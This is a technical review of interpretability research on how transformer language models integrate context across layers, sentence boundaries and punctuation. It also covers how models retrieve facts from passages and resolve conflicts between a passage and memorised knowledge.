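$$\delta[k]=\sum_{d=1}^{N}\big(\Theta[k+d,\,k]-\Theta[k-1+d,\,k-1]\big), \qquad N = 11$$

When $k$ is the first word of a sentence, the first term measures that word's influence within its own sentence, and the second measures the influence of the previous sentence's last word across the boundary. The terms cancel if only distance matters, and $\delta$ is positive if the boundary weakens influence.

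In GPT-2, the median at sentence boundaries rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. It stayed near zero away from boundaries, and in the untrained model it was near zero at boundaries too. A layer's activations tend to grow with depth, and the formula doesn't divide by their size, so this growth may explain some of the rise. But larger activations alone wouldn't produce a jump only at sentence boundaries.

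The effect was about equally strong for 8-word and 36-word sentences. It also appeared, with a similar rise across layers, when Skrill and Norman-Haignere replaced the sentences with six-word noun phrases. This fits poorly with a strict reading of the growing-span claim. If each layer handled larger units than the one before, we would expect the effect of noun-phrase boundaries to peak in earlier layers than the effect of sentence boundaries.

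*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) offers some independent support from a model with 12 attention heads per layer. In layer 11, a token's attention output resembled those of tokens in the same sentence more than those of tokens in other sentences. Similarity was spread almost evenly over the whole text in layer 1 but concentrated among close neighbours in layer 6, so the range did not widen steadily across layers. This doesn't contradict the word-swap result, because similarity between outputs isn't the same as influence, but it suggests that the shape of the trend depends on the measure.

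### Which layers fetch the distant words

Layer 11 can have a long window even if its own attention didn't read the distant words. Attention in layer 5 may have already brought information from them to the current position, and the residual stream then carries it up to layer 11.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at every token up to a chosen point and measured what changed at the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had large effects on those later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the very top. The sample was small, with only ten grade-school maths problems.

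In Llama 3.1 8B, they also replaced each token's hidden state with an uninformative average, one token and one layer at a time. On an arithmetic prompt, this had an effect until about the middle of the network and almost none above it. The results were less clear for a question needing two facts, though the effect was again small in the second half. If this holds for ordinary prose, integration windows should grow mainly in the first half of these models and carry over to the later layers. GPT-2's power-law tail kept getting heavier well into its second half, but neither study ran both tests on the same model.

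At first sight, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, seem to have found that the span shrinks with depth rather than grows. In four models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, they measured layer conductance, a gradient-based estimate of how much the next-word prediction depends on the hidden state at each position in a given layer. Each input was a ten-word window. In early layers, the last two words accounted for 30–40% of the total conductance, compared with 20% if all ten had counted equally. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer almost all the conductance came from the last word.

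The two findings are consistent. Conductance shows which positions the prediction still depends on at a given depth, and the integration window measures how much earlier text has affected the state at one position. As information accumulates at the last position, its window widens and the prediction depends less on the other positions. In the final layer it depends only on the last position, because the model computes the next word from that position's hidden state alone. Rahimi and colleagues found nearly identical profiles (correlations above 0.99) when they scrambled the words, so this narrowing to the last position doesn't depend on sentence structure.

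### What a missing full stop changes

Hidden states can change without affecting what the model predicts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, therefore measured predictions directly. They gave a model 100 words of an article and recorded its probabilities for the next word. They then kept only the last $w$ words intact, and either deleted the earlier ones, shuffled them or replaced them with random words. The local-prediction deficit is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

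$$\text{Deficit}(w,d)=\text{JSD}(N_{w,d},\,M_{w,d})$$

Here $N$ is the prediction from the intact text, $M$ is the prediction from the altered text, and $d$ is the distance from the target word back to the first word of its sentence. When $d$ is 10, a window of eight words holds only part of the sentence before the target, and a window of ten holds every word of the sentence before the target. Liu and Ding varied $d$ and the window length from 1 to 20, with 1,000 articles at each distance, in English and Chinese.

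In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the deficit fell along a power law as the window grew, dropped sharply when the window reached the start of the sentence, and then levelled off. The drop was separated from the general decline by fitting a power law in $w$ and $d$ and comparing the residuals on either side of the boundary. A GPT-2 with random weights did not show the drop. It was about the same in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion weights, and with 1,000 words of context instead of 100. Human volunteers who continued Chinese articles by hand showed a weaker drop.

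Liu and Ding then removed the possible cues one at a time. Deleting the punctuation mark just before the current sentence nearly eliminated the boundary effect. Randomly replacing nouns and verbs, which made the sentences meaningless but kept the punctuation and most of the grammar, only weakened it. Commas followed by a conjunction also acted as boundaries in Chinese, where a complete sentence often follows a comma. In English, their effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. Punctuation therefore explains most of the effect, with sentence structure alone explaining very little.

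This seems to contradict Skrill and Norman-Haignere, who removed all punctuation and still found sentence boundaries in GPT-2's hidden states. Differences between the studies might explain this. Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured units inside the network, many of which may have little effect on next-word prediction. They also joined sentences chosen at random, so every boundary was an abrupt change of subject. The boundary effect was smaller in natural paragraphs, though still present. Deleting one full stop from a normally punctuated article also creates a run-on sentence, which may disrupt a model's predictions more than removing all punctuation does. Neither study tested these explanations, but the safest conclusion is that a full stop matters a great deal for prediction and isn't the only boundary cue that affects hidden states.

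Liu and Ding compared only final predictions, so their results don't show which layers respond to the full stop. Nor do they mean that models ignore earlier sentences. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), limiting every layer of a trained transformer to the nearest 64 positions raised its loss by 0.36 nats per token, equivalent to cutting the probability of each correct token by about 30%. This happened even though successive layers can still relay information from further back. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026), which studied a different type of network, likewise found that information passing between sentences was essential for explaining how long people take to read.

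### Is a sentence summarised at its end?

He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran English stories through Qwen3 4B and calculated several properties for each word. They describe a reorganisation of the model's hidden states at sentence boundaries. This could seem to confirm the natural guess that the network compresses each sentence into its final token and later reads that token instead of the separate words. The sentence would then have a real place in a network that otherwise has only tokens.

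The size of the word-to-word update, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring words, peaked at the first word of a new sentence. Local dimensionality estimates how many independent directions the nearby hidden states vary in, using the 100 nearest words from the same story. In the last layer, it peaked at the final word of a sentence. The path from one word's last-layer state to the next was also straightest there.

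They also measured how sharply a single word's hidden state turns as it passes up the layers. If $\delta^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell+1)} - h^{(\ell)}$ is the step from one layer to the next, the curvature across layers is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L-1}\Big(1-\cos\big(\delta^{(\ell-1)},\,\delta^{(\ell)}\big)\Big)$$

A related measure divides the total length of the path by the straight-line distance between its ends. If a state moved 3 units in one direction and then 4 at right angles to it, the curvature would be 1 and the ratio 7/5, or 1.4. A perfectly straight path would have a curvature of 0 and a ratio of 1. Both measures fell at the last word of a sentence, so the states for those words took a more direct path through the network.

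"Reorganisation" refers to these changes happening together. Knowing that a word ended a sentence helped to predict dimensionality and curvature even after He and colleagues accounted for grammatical complexity and how well the word fitted its neighbours. It helped much less in predicting the size of the update or how surprising the word was. But none of the measures tests what the final hidden state contains, or whether the model uses it for later words, so they can't show that the model summarises the sentence there. They also can't place the change at a particular depth, because the curvature is a single average over all the layers.

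The higher dimensionality may also have more mundane explanations. He and colleagues averaged the full stop's hidden state into that of the word before it, so the state of a sentence-final word partly represents punctuation. Last-layer states also mostly serve to predict the next token, and almost anything can follow a full stop, which might by itself raise the dimensionality.

Testing whether a full stop summarises its sentence requires an intervention. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown to questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then replaced the hidden state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple". If the full stop summarises its sentence, the model should answer as though its input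 included "Ben is purple".

In DeepSeek, the success rate of swapping the full stop jumped from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the sentence's words but not its full stop worked in the first layers and stopped working around layer 4. The fact therefore seems to move from the words to the full stop within a few layers, then elsewhere. In Gemma, swapping the full stop did almost nothing.

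Chauhan and colleagues also set hidden states to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer. The same was true in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough. But the question mark comes at the end of their example prompts, so one would expect the relevant information to collect there whether or not the model summarises sentences.

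Some models summarise a sentence at its full stop, at least for short artificial facts, and others apparently don't. In GPT-2 this happens around layer 4, whereas integration windows follow sentences most strongly near layer 12, so a model can evidently use a sentence-sized summary well before that point.

Full stops may not be special in this respect either. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct all the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. Punctuation and words such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave the worst. On a test with facts scattered through long texts, deleting punctuation lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 38.8% to 35.9%, but deleting common function words lowered it more, to 33.1%. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the edited text was odd. The reconstruction pooled all the layers,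 so it can't show where in the network the information reaches these tokens.

### One swap, followed to the third sentence

An experimenter gives a model three 12-word sentences: "The museum in Paris opened a new wing to visitors last spring. It holds old maps and a small collection of letters from sailors. The new director plans to show more of them later this summer." The experimenter then replaces "Paris" with "Rome" and looks at the hidden state of "plans", 24 words later.

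The median values for GPT-2 give a rough idea of the size of the change. At this distance the exponential part has vanished. In an early layer, the power law leaves about $0.108 \times 25^{-1.022} \approx 0.004$, or 0.4% of the change at "Paris" itself. In a late layer it leaves about $0.274 \times 25^{-0.512} \approx 0.053$, or 5%. These figures combine medians from neighbouring layers, so only the order of magnitude means much. The competing accounts predict:

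| Account | Early layer, at "plans" | Late layer, at "plans" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict steps from words to sentences to passages | No change | A clear change, in layers that span several sentences |
| Window depends only on distance | About 0.4% | About 5%, wherever the sentences end |
| Window follows sentences in late layers | About 0.4%, with little effect from the boundaries | Less than if "Paris" were 24 words back in the same sentence |
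| Full stop summarises the sentence | Little change until the full stop has absorbed the fact | A change that mostly disappears if one restores the original state at the first full stop |
| Untrained network | Much the same change as at nearer words | Much the same change as at nearer words |

Skrill and Norman-Haignere's data favour the third row. The first row is slightly wrong, because influence in early layers fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of a word or phrase. The fourth row is compatible with the third. Testing it would require an intervention at the full stop, and the result would probably differ between models. Liu and Ding's findings don't lead to a prediction for either column, but they suggest that the swap would have little effect on the word after "plans" unless that word depended on the city.

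### From sentences to passages

There is much less evidence about stretches longer than a sentence. Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested texts written by ChatGPT, each with three paragraphs of three 12-word sentences. If later layers followed paragraphs as well as sentences, influence should drop more at a paragraph boundary than at an ordinary sentence boundary. They found no larger drop, but they point out that the topic didn't always change between paragraphs, so the test may have been too weak to detect one.

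In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) trained a different kind of network on an invented language in which three letters make a word and three words make a sentence. The network's windows grew exponentially with depth, and its deeper layers held stable states across whole units. This shows that a network can learn such a hierarchy when the data contain nothing else.

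In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) found that the topic of the paragraph Gemma 2 9B is about to write becomes much easier to read from its hidden states at the paragraph break. They transplanted the hidden states of single tokens into an empty prompt and let the model continue. The continuations' similarity to the next paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the line break and 0.65 after it. In a separate test on one pair of prompts, layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence on the new topic. These experiments did not measure how far back any layer reads.

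None of these experiments measured influence across the boundary between separately retrieved passages in a prompt. The closest case is Skrill and Norman-Haignere's sequence of unrelated sentences, where the boundary effect was stronger than in natural paragraphs. Retrieved passages usually come from different documents but concern the same question, so the effect at their boundaries might be somewhere between those two in strength.

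## Facts found only in the context: where they form and where they are gathered

An integration window shows that earlier text has changed a hidden state, but not whether the state now holds a particular fact from that text. If the fact is already stored in the model's weights, a probe can't show this either, because the fact may have come from the weights. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* by asking for the password of the president's laptop, which no model could supply from memory.

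### An invented password

Ju and colleagues generated four random ten-character passwords and had ChatGPT write 100 texts stating each one. A Llama 2 chat model read one text and then a question, and gave the right password 98.25% of the time. The researchers trained a linear probe for every layer and every token of the question to identify which of the four passwords the text had contained. The question never changed, so any difference in its tokens' hidden states between runs had to come from the text before it.

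They scored the probes by usable information rather than accuracy:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h)$$

The first term is the probe's uncertainty, in bits, when it gets an empty input. The second is its uncertainty when it gets the hidden state $h$, measured as the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right password. With four equally common passwords, the first term is 2 bits. A probe that always gives the right password a probability of 1/4 therefore scores 0, one that always gives it 1/2 scores 1, and one that is always certain of it scores 2. A probe that is confidently wrong on the test texts scores below 0. The measure keeps rising after accuracy reaches 100%, as the probe becomes more certain.

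The table below shows the scores for the question's last token in Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers. In the last two columns, irrelevant texts separated the password from the question.

| Layers | No irrelevant text | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| 30–34 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.11 | −0.44 |
| 40–44 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 45–49 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
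| 50–54 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Without irrelevant text, the password starts to become readable at the last token around layer 25 and is almost fully readable by layer 45. It becomes less readable in later layers, but the model may still have it, since the last layers mainly prepare the next token, which in a chat model may be a word like "The" rather than the password.

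When irrelevant text separated the password from the question, the question's last token picked up the password later, around layers 40 to 44. One irrelevant text caused most of the delay that five did, and the model still answered almost every question correctly. Ju and colleagues conclude that models gradually forget earlier context because the new text interferes with what they have already encoded. This is unlikely, because the irrelevant texts came after the password, and the causal mask prevents later text from changing the hidden states there. "Delayed" describes the result better than "forgotten", though all the numbers come from a single question.

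To see which tokens receive a fact first, Ju and colleagues used 50 well-known facts, each with 100 texts supporting the truth and 100 supporting a false alternative. In the lower layers, probes found more information at the words naming the subject and relation, such as "London" and "capital", than at the other words of the question. In the upper layers, they found as much at the other words, and then more. A heatmap for the password question showed a similar order in Llama 2 13B, with "password" ahead of the function words. The 50-fact comparison is harder to interpret because its texts differed in more than the fact. For example, one set described Mike Flanagan's career in film and the other his skill with Photoshop, so a probe could succeed by recognising the topic.

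### Counting records in a long text

Probes can't show which hidden states a model needs to answer, but a counting experiment comes closer. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to ten records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86," through about 10,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays. The model had to give the number of records immediately after the supplied text "Total:", so all the information it needed had to reach that colon. The models were Qwen3 8B, with 36 layers, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with 42. From their interventions, Shan and colleagues infer three stages, which they call form, retrieve and consolidate.

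For the first stage, they replaced every record with ordinary text of the same length, which removed what the model was supposed to count. Then, at one layer at a time, they restored the hidden states that the records had produced in the original run. With $N$ as the true count and $E$ as the model's expected answer, averaged over the numbers 1 to 10 by their probabilities, the effect is

$$\frac{|E_{\text{corrupt}} - N| - |E_{\text{restored}} - N|}{N}$$

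If there are eight records and restoring them moves the expected answer from 2 to 6, the effect is $(6-2)/8$, or 50%. The measured effect was 47–50% at layer 1 and fell below 5% past layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma. Copying the ordinary text's states into an intact run did corresponding damage. The effect could not reach 100% because both models often miscounted even the intact text.

Shan and colleagues take this as evidence that representations of the count form in shallow layers. But the effect would be large at layer 1 whichever layer did the counting, because restoring a record there gives the model something close to the original words, which all the later layers can still process. The curve is better evidence for when information has left the records. In Qwen, restoring them no longer helps by layer 23.

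Gemma's layers after the 24th reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers, so changing a record's hidden state there can't alter what later heads read from it. This reuse guarantees a negligible effect beyond layer 24, but it doesn't explain why the effect had already faded by layer 18.

Probes roughly indicate the layers at which information about the count forms. From a record's final token, a simple classifier could identify the record's place in the sequence, from first to tenth, 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, compared with 10% by chance. It did best at layer 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Gemma. The models may not use this running number. When Shan and colleagues pushed the last record's states along the direction that encodes it, Gemma's answers didn't change and Qwen's didn't reliably move the intended way. The number also rises with position in the text, so the probe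 could partly be detecting position.

One control counts against the idea that a model stores a sentence in its last token. Restoring only the final token of each record had almost no effect, within 1.5 percentage points of zero. The running number could be read from that token, but the model evidently needed the states of the other words too.

For the retrieval stage, they looked for heads at the colon that attended to many records at once. They scored each head by

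$$B_h = \frac{M_h \exp(H_h)}{N}$$

where $M_h$ is the share of the head's attention that falls on records and $H_h$ is the entropy of how it divides that share among them. A head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over ten records scores 0.6, and one that puts the same 60% on a single record scores 0.06. High-scoring heads were mostly in layers 22 to 29 in Qwen and 30 to 36 in Gemma. Silencing the top 32 in Qwen changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Silencing the top six in Gemma changed it by 24.7%, against 6.0%. Shan and colleagues call these middle layers, but they are between 61% and 86% of the way up.

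To test consolidation, the researchers copied the colon's hidden state from one prompt (the donor) into another with a different count. When they did this at the final layer, the answer matched the donor prompt in 23 of 24 cases in Qwen and all 26 in Gemma. This was nearly guaranteed, because the colon's final-layer state alone determines the next token.

In a more informative, chained test, the researchers restored the records' states at layer 9 in Qwen, then removed a few count-related directions from either the output of selected retrieval heads at layer 24 or the colon's state at layer 30. Compared with removing unrelated directions of similar size, the first removal raised the error by 12.6% of the true count and the second by 53.9%. Results in Gemma were similar. Removing both raised the error by less than would be expected if the heads and the colon were on separate routes, which fits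 a single path from the records through the heads to the colon. The smaller effect at the heads suggests that much of the information also takes other routes.

This path describes a model that answers immediately, and it works badly for long lists. Across 12 groups of models reading only 1,000 tokens, median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 0% with twenty. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they listed the records one by one and were far more accurate. Once Qwen had written its list, deleting the hidden states of the records in the prompt left its accuracy at 97%, while deleting those of the list cut it to 1%. A model that reasons in writing can therefore gather facts over many tokens and answer from its own text, so the order of layers within one pass describes only part of the process.

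### By position, by wording or by pointer

Counting requires every record, but most questions require one item and not its neighbours. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) identified three ways in which a model can find it, using pairs of prompts like these:

| | Original prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
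| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the last token's hidden state from the donor into the original, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. The new answer reveals what that state contained:

- If it held a position ("the second item"), the model now answers "jam".
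- If it held the wording of the question ("Ann"), the model looks up Ann in the original list and answers "ale".
- If it held a pointer to the donor's answer, the model finds that word in the original list and answers "pie".

The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The pointer is needed for questions like "Who loves tea?" Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the causal mask keeps information about "tea" out of the hidden states at "Tim", so the model can't find Tim by looking for a name whose hidden states contain that information. Instead, the token "tea" receives a pointer back to "Tim", the same word in the question copies that pointer, and the last token uses it to retrieve "Tim".

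To check that the pointer was not simply the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. The copied state did not make the model output "cod", but the state from one layer later did. Before that later layer, then, the state held a pointer to a word rather than the word itself.

With 20 items in the list, position worked well for the first and last and poorly in between, where it explained only about 20% of answers. The researchers could predict the model's preferences closely by adding the three signals:

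$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the score of item $i$, and $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the three signals select. The positional signal is a bell curve spread over neighbouring items and widest in the middle of the list, while the other two signals each select exactly one item. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted distribution is identical to the model's, this formula scored about 0.95. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which part of an item the model had to return. Predictions based on the older view, that the model picks the item at position $i_P$, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely.

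The mixture depends on how a model represents position. Many models use rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into every attention score. Newer hybrids vary this between layers, for instance by applying it only in layers that attend to nearby text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of test on 22 models. Position was the most common mechanism in all 13 models with uniform rotary encoding and in none of the nine hybrids. Four examples, in percentages of all cases:

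| Model | Position | Wording | Pointer | Neither changed nor explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.3 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 4 4B (hybrid) | 17.6 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 35.5 |

The last column combines unchanged answers with answers that none of the three mechanisms predicts. It is large enough that the three mechanisms can't fully explain the results.

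A comparison of small models that were trained alike except for their attention design suggests that rotary encoding causes the difference. Removing it from the long-range layers cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. When the prompt held four values under one key and the models had to return them all, their score rose from 35.0% to 80.8%. But when they had to pick one of four keys that shared two of their four words, their accuracy fell from 84.6% to 57.4%. A hybrid might therefore be good at collecting everything the passages contain about one company, but bad at distinguishing two companies with similar names.

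### What the surrounding words contribute

If the model fetches an item from its original place, it may not need the other words in the passage. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, using prompts that state a name, such as that of a friend called Einstein, and then ask for it. When only a block of 8 to 12 layers could read the name, the model never recovered it if the block was in the first half of the network, but did if it was in the second half, especially around layer 20 and near the end.

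They then stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, while the last token still could. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell", and in two of the five templates it often failed altogether. But when the last token could attend only to the surrounding words, almost every answer was wrong. The surrounding words help the last token attend to the name, but generally don't store it. In the two difficult templates, letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers restored much of the accuracy.

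A passage can also change the situation an earlier one described. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models a text in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, told them to swap the contents, and asked what Box R contains. In Gemma 2 9B, patching traced "sock" from its original mention to the answer in the later layers. Information about the swap travelled separately and had its strongest effect at the last token, where it directed attention to the right object. The model therefore seems to resolve the swap when the question arrives, rather than updating its representation of the boxes beforehand. A set of 38 of the model's 672 heads was enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

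### An order of stages, not of text sizes

These experiments support the view that tokens in a record or clause first take in information from one another, and that attention heads in the upper half of the network then carry what the answer requires to the last token. This order goes from local to global, so it fits a very loose version of the growing-span claim.

The stricter version requires an intermediate step in which the model combines words into sentences and sentences into passages before using them. Neither the counting nor the swap experiment found such a step. Heads in the same band of layers collect records from all over a 10,000-token text, and they need more than the last token of each sentence. In the swap task, the object comes directly from the word that names it. The running number at each record also depends on records that may be thousands of tokens back, and it is most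 readable before the main retrieval layers. But none of these studies looked specifically for passage-sized units, and such units would be of little use for a list of unrelated records. The studies also can't test the merging-order claim, because stored knowledge contains no competing answer.

The depth at which retrieval happens is the finding most likely to apply to retrieved prose, since different tasks give similar results. In Qwen3 8B, the counting heads begin at layer 22, and Enouen and Galhotra put the last layer before the model fetches an item at about 24. The agreement isn't exact, because He, Liu and colleagues found that attention to a name mattered less around layer 24 than in the layers on either side.

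Some evidence suggests that the three ways of finding an item also persist in more natural text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the phrasing of each item and when they put filler sentences between items. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the signal from wording was weaker and the positional signal had almost vanished for most of the first half of the list.

A more serious limit is that all of Shan and colleagues' records used the same phrase, which the question repeated. According to *HeadMem* (2026), retrieval heads in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models look up the question's own tokens in the context and miss evidence that shares none of them. Masking 16 such heads in Llama lowered its score on a long-context retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking random heads gave a median score of 79.3. Retrieving an answer from a passage worded differently from the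 question may therefore depend on different heads, or on earlier layers that relate the two wordings. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) also found that the heads that retrieve change from one generated token to the next. A prose answer takes many tokens, so a map made at a single colon could miss most of the heads involved.

Finally, models rarely process text about real people and places without using stored knowledge. When He, Liu and colleagues added "a physicist" after "Einstein" and blocked the last token from attending to the name, the model recovered the name more often than without the description. Adding a wrong profession or "a human" did not help. The description carried the name only when it matched the model's stored knowledge about Einstein.

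## Entity tokens: how a contradicting passage suppresses recall

When a prompt names an entity the model knows about, early MLP layers start adding facts about it at the entity's last token, well before the last prompt token holds an answer. If a passage comes earlier in the prompt, that entity token can attend to it in those same layers. The passage could therefore interfere with recall at "Tower", and the model could begin to combine the passage with its stored knowledge there.

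### Causal tracing with a passage in the prompt

*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) looked for this interference with causal tracing, the method in which Meng and colleagues added noise to an entity's name and then restored one activation at a time. The prompts were unfinished facts such as "Eavan Boland was born in", and for each one GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 100 words that contained the right answer once. Over 50 prompts in Llama 2 7B, restoring the MLP outputs at the entity tokens raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on about 1,200 prompts and reported that a passage reduced the effect tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2,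 a smaller model. Both papers conclude that models hardly use parametric memory once they have a passage.

The two conditions in the first study aren't comparable, though. Wadhwa and colleagues added noise only to the entity's name when there was no passage, but to both the name and the whole passage when there was one. With a passage, restoring an MLP output might therefore recover less of the answer's probability even if the MLPs recalled the fact exactly as before, because later tokens can still attend to a hundred noised words. Adding noise to the name alone wouldn't help much, because the passages agreed with the model's memory and would still supply the answer, leaving little probability to recover. The prompt also told the model to use the context "and not prior knowledge".

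In a second test, Wadhwa and colleagues blocked attention from the last prompt token to the entity, both with and without a passage. In Llama 2, this lowered the answer's probability by about 95% without the passage and by less than 5% with it. (Ghosh and colleagues give the first figure as only 20%, but Wadhwa and colleagues report 20% for blocking attention to the answer word in the passage.) The test shows that a model with a passage can do without the entity token. It may still be recalling Dublin, since a model with two sources for the same answer can lose either one with little effect.

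A knowledge conflict removes this ambiguity. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues had already used one in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), where a language model wrote false encyclopedia-style paragraphs. In every case, they replaced the entity's name with non-text tokens, then restored all the layers at one token simultaneously. When GPT-2 XL or Llama 2 7B had answered from memory, the MLPs at the last entity token had a large effect. When the model had followed the paragraph, no single component stood out. Using 18 such measurements, a classifier identified which source GPT-2 XL had followed with 92.8% accuracy.

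But Monea and colleagues always measured the effect on the answer the model gave. If that answer was Rome, restoring MLPs that recall Paris wouldn't make Rome more likely. The result would look the same whether those MLPs had stopped recalling Paris or the passage had outweighed them.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied Atlas, a model trained together with a retriever. They replaced the right answer in the retrieved text with a wrong one and found that the wrong answer's tokens carried nearly all the effect on the output. The words for the entity and the relation mattered in early layers, which Farahani and Johansson interpret as a check on whether the text is relevant. Asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered Stockholm when the text read "Milan became well-known since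 1634", but Milan when the text also mentioned Sweden. This result concerns only entity words in the passage, and because Atlas's encoder has no causal mask, the layers where those words matter don't carry over to a model that reads from left to right.

### The same building, named or pictured

Paraselli and colleagues tested directly whether a contradicting passage weakens recall at the entity token. They used models that accept both images and text, so they could present the same entity by name or by picture without changing the passage or the question. Comparing the two tests whether timing matters. If the passage has to reach the entity token before the early MLPs have recalled the fact, then it should not weaken recall for an entity that the model takes longer to recognise.

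The dataset contains 37,970 pairs of an entity and a false statement about it: 2,856 about celebrities, 16,230 about buildings and 18,884 about artworks. Each prompt contained a short text with one altered fact, followed by the entity and the question. The instructions were to use "the context information and your knowledge", so the model could answer from either source.

They filtered the pairs separately for each model, keeping only facts the model could recall. The model had to name the entity from its picture and answer the question correctly from both the name and the picture, with no passage. Few pairs passed; Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, kept 1,528, or 4%. This filter avoids the weakness in CLEAR's training labels, which marked every altered fact as a conflict, but it also limits the findings to facts the model recalls well.

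When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the memory answer for 5 of the 224 remaining pairs (2.23%) when the prompt named the building and for 186 (83.04%) when it showed a picture. The table gives the percentage of memory answers for four kinds of question, first for named entities and then for pictured ones.

| Model | Building's country | Artwork's artist | Celebrity's occupation | Celebrity's birth year |
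|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 / 83 | 6 / 37 | 10 / 25 | 3 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 12 / 13 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22 / 35 | 4 / 52 | 26 / 61 | 2 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 81 / 83 | 24 / 64 | 43 / 60 | 1 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35 / 56 | 15 / 24 | 14 / 22 | 3 / 3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89 / 99 | 26 / 75 | 49 / 77 | 0 / 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 91 / 98 | 37 / 85 | 60 / 75 | 7 / 4 |

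The 80-point gap is by far the largest. Gemma 3 27B has almost no gap, and for artists it gave more memory answers when the prompt named the artwork. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still have gaps. Birth years show little or no gap in any model. Three of the models gave the memory answer for more than 80% of buildings even when the prompt named them, so models often answer from memory despite a contradicting passage about a named entity.

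Some of the remaining comparisons are based on very few cases. On questions about architects, Ministral 3 8B gave the memory answer 30% of the time when the building was named and 60% when it was pictured, but only ten pairs had passed the filter.

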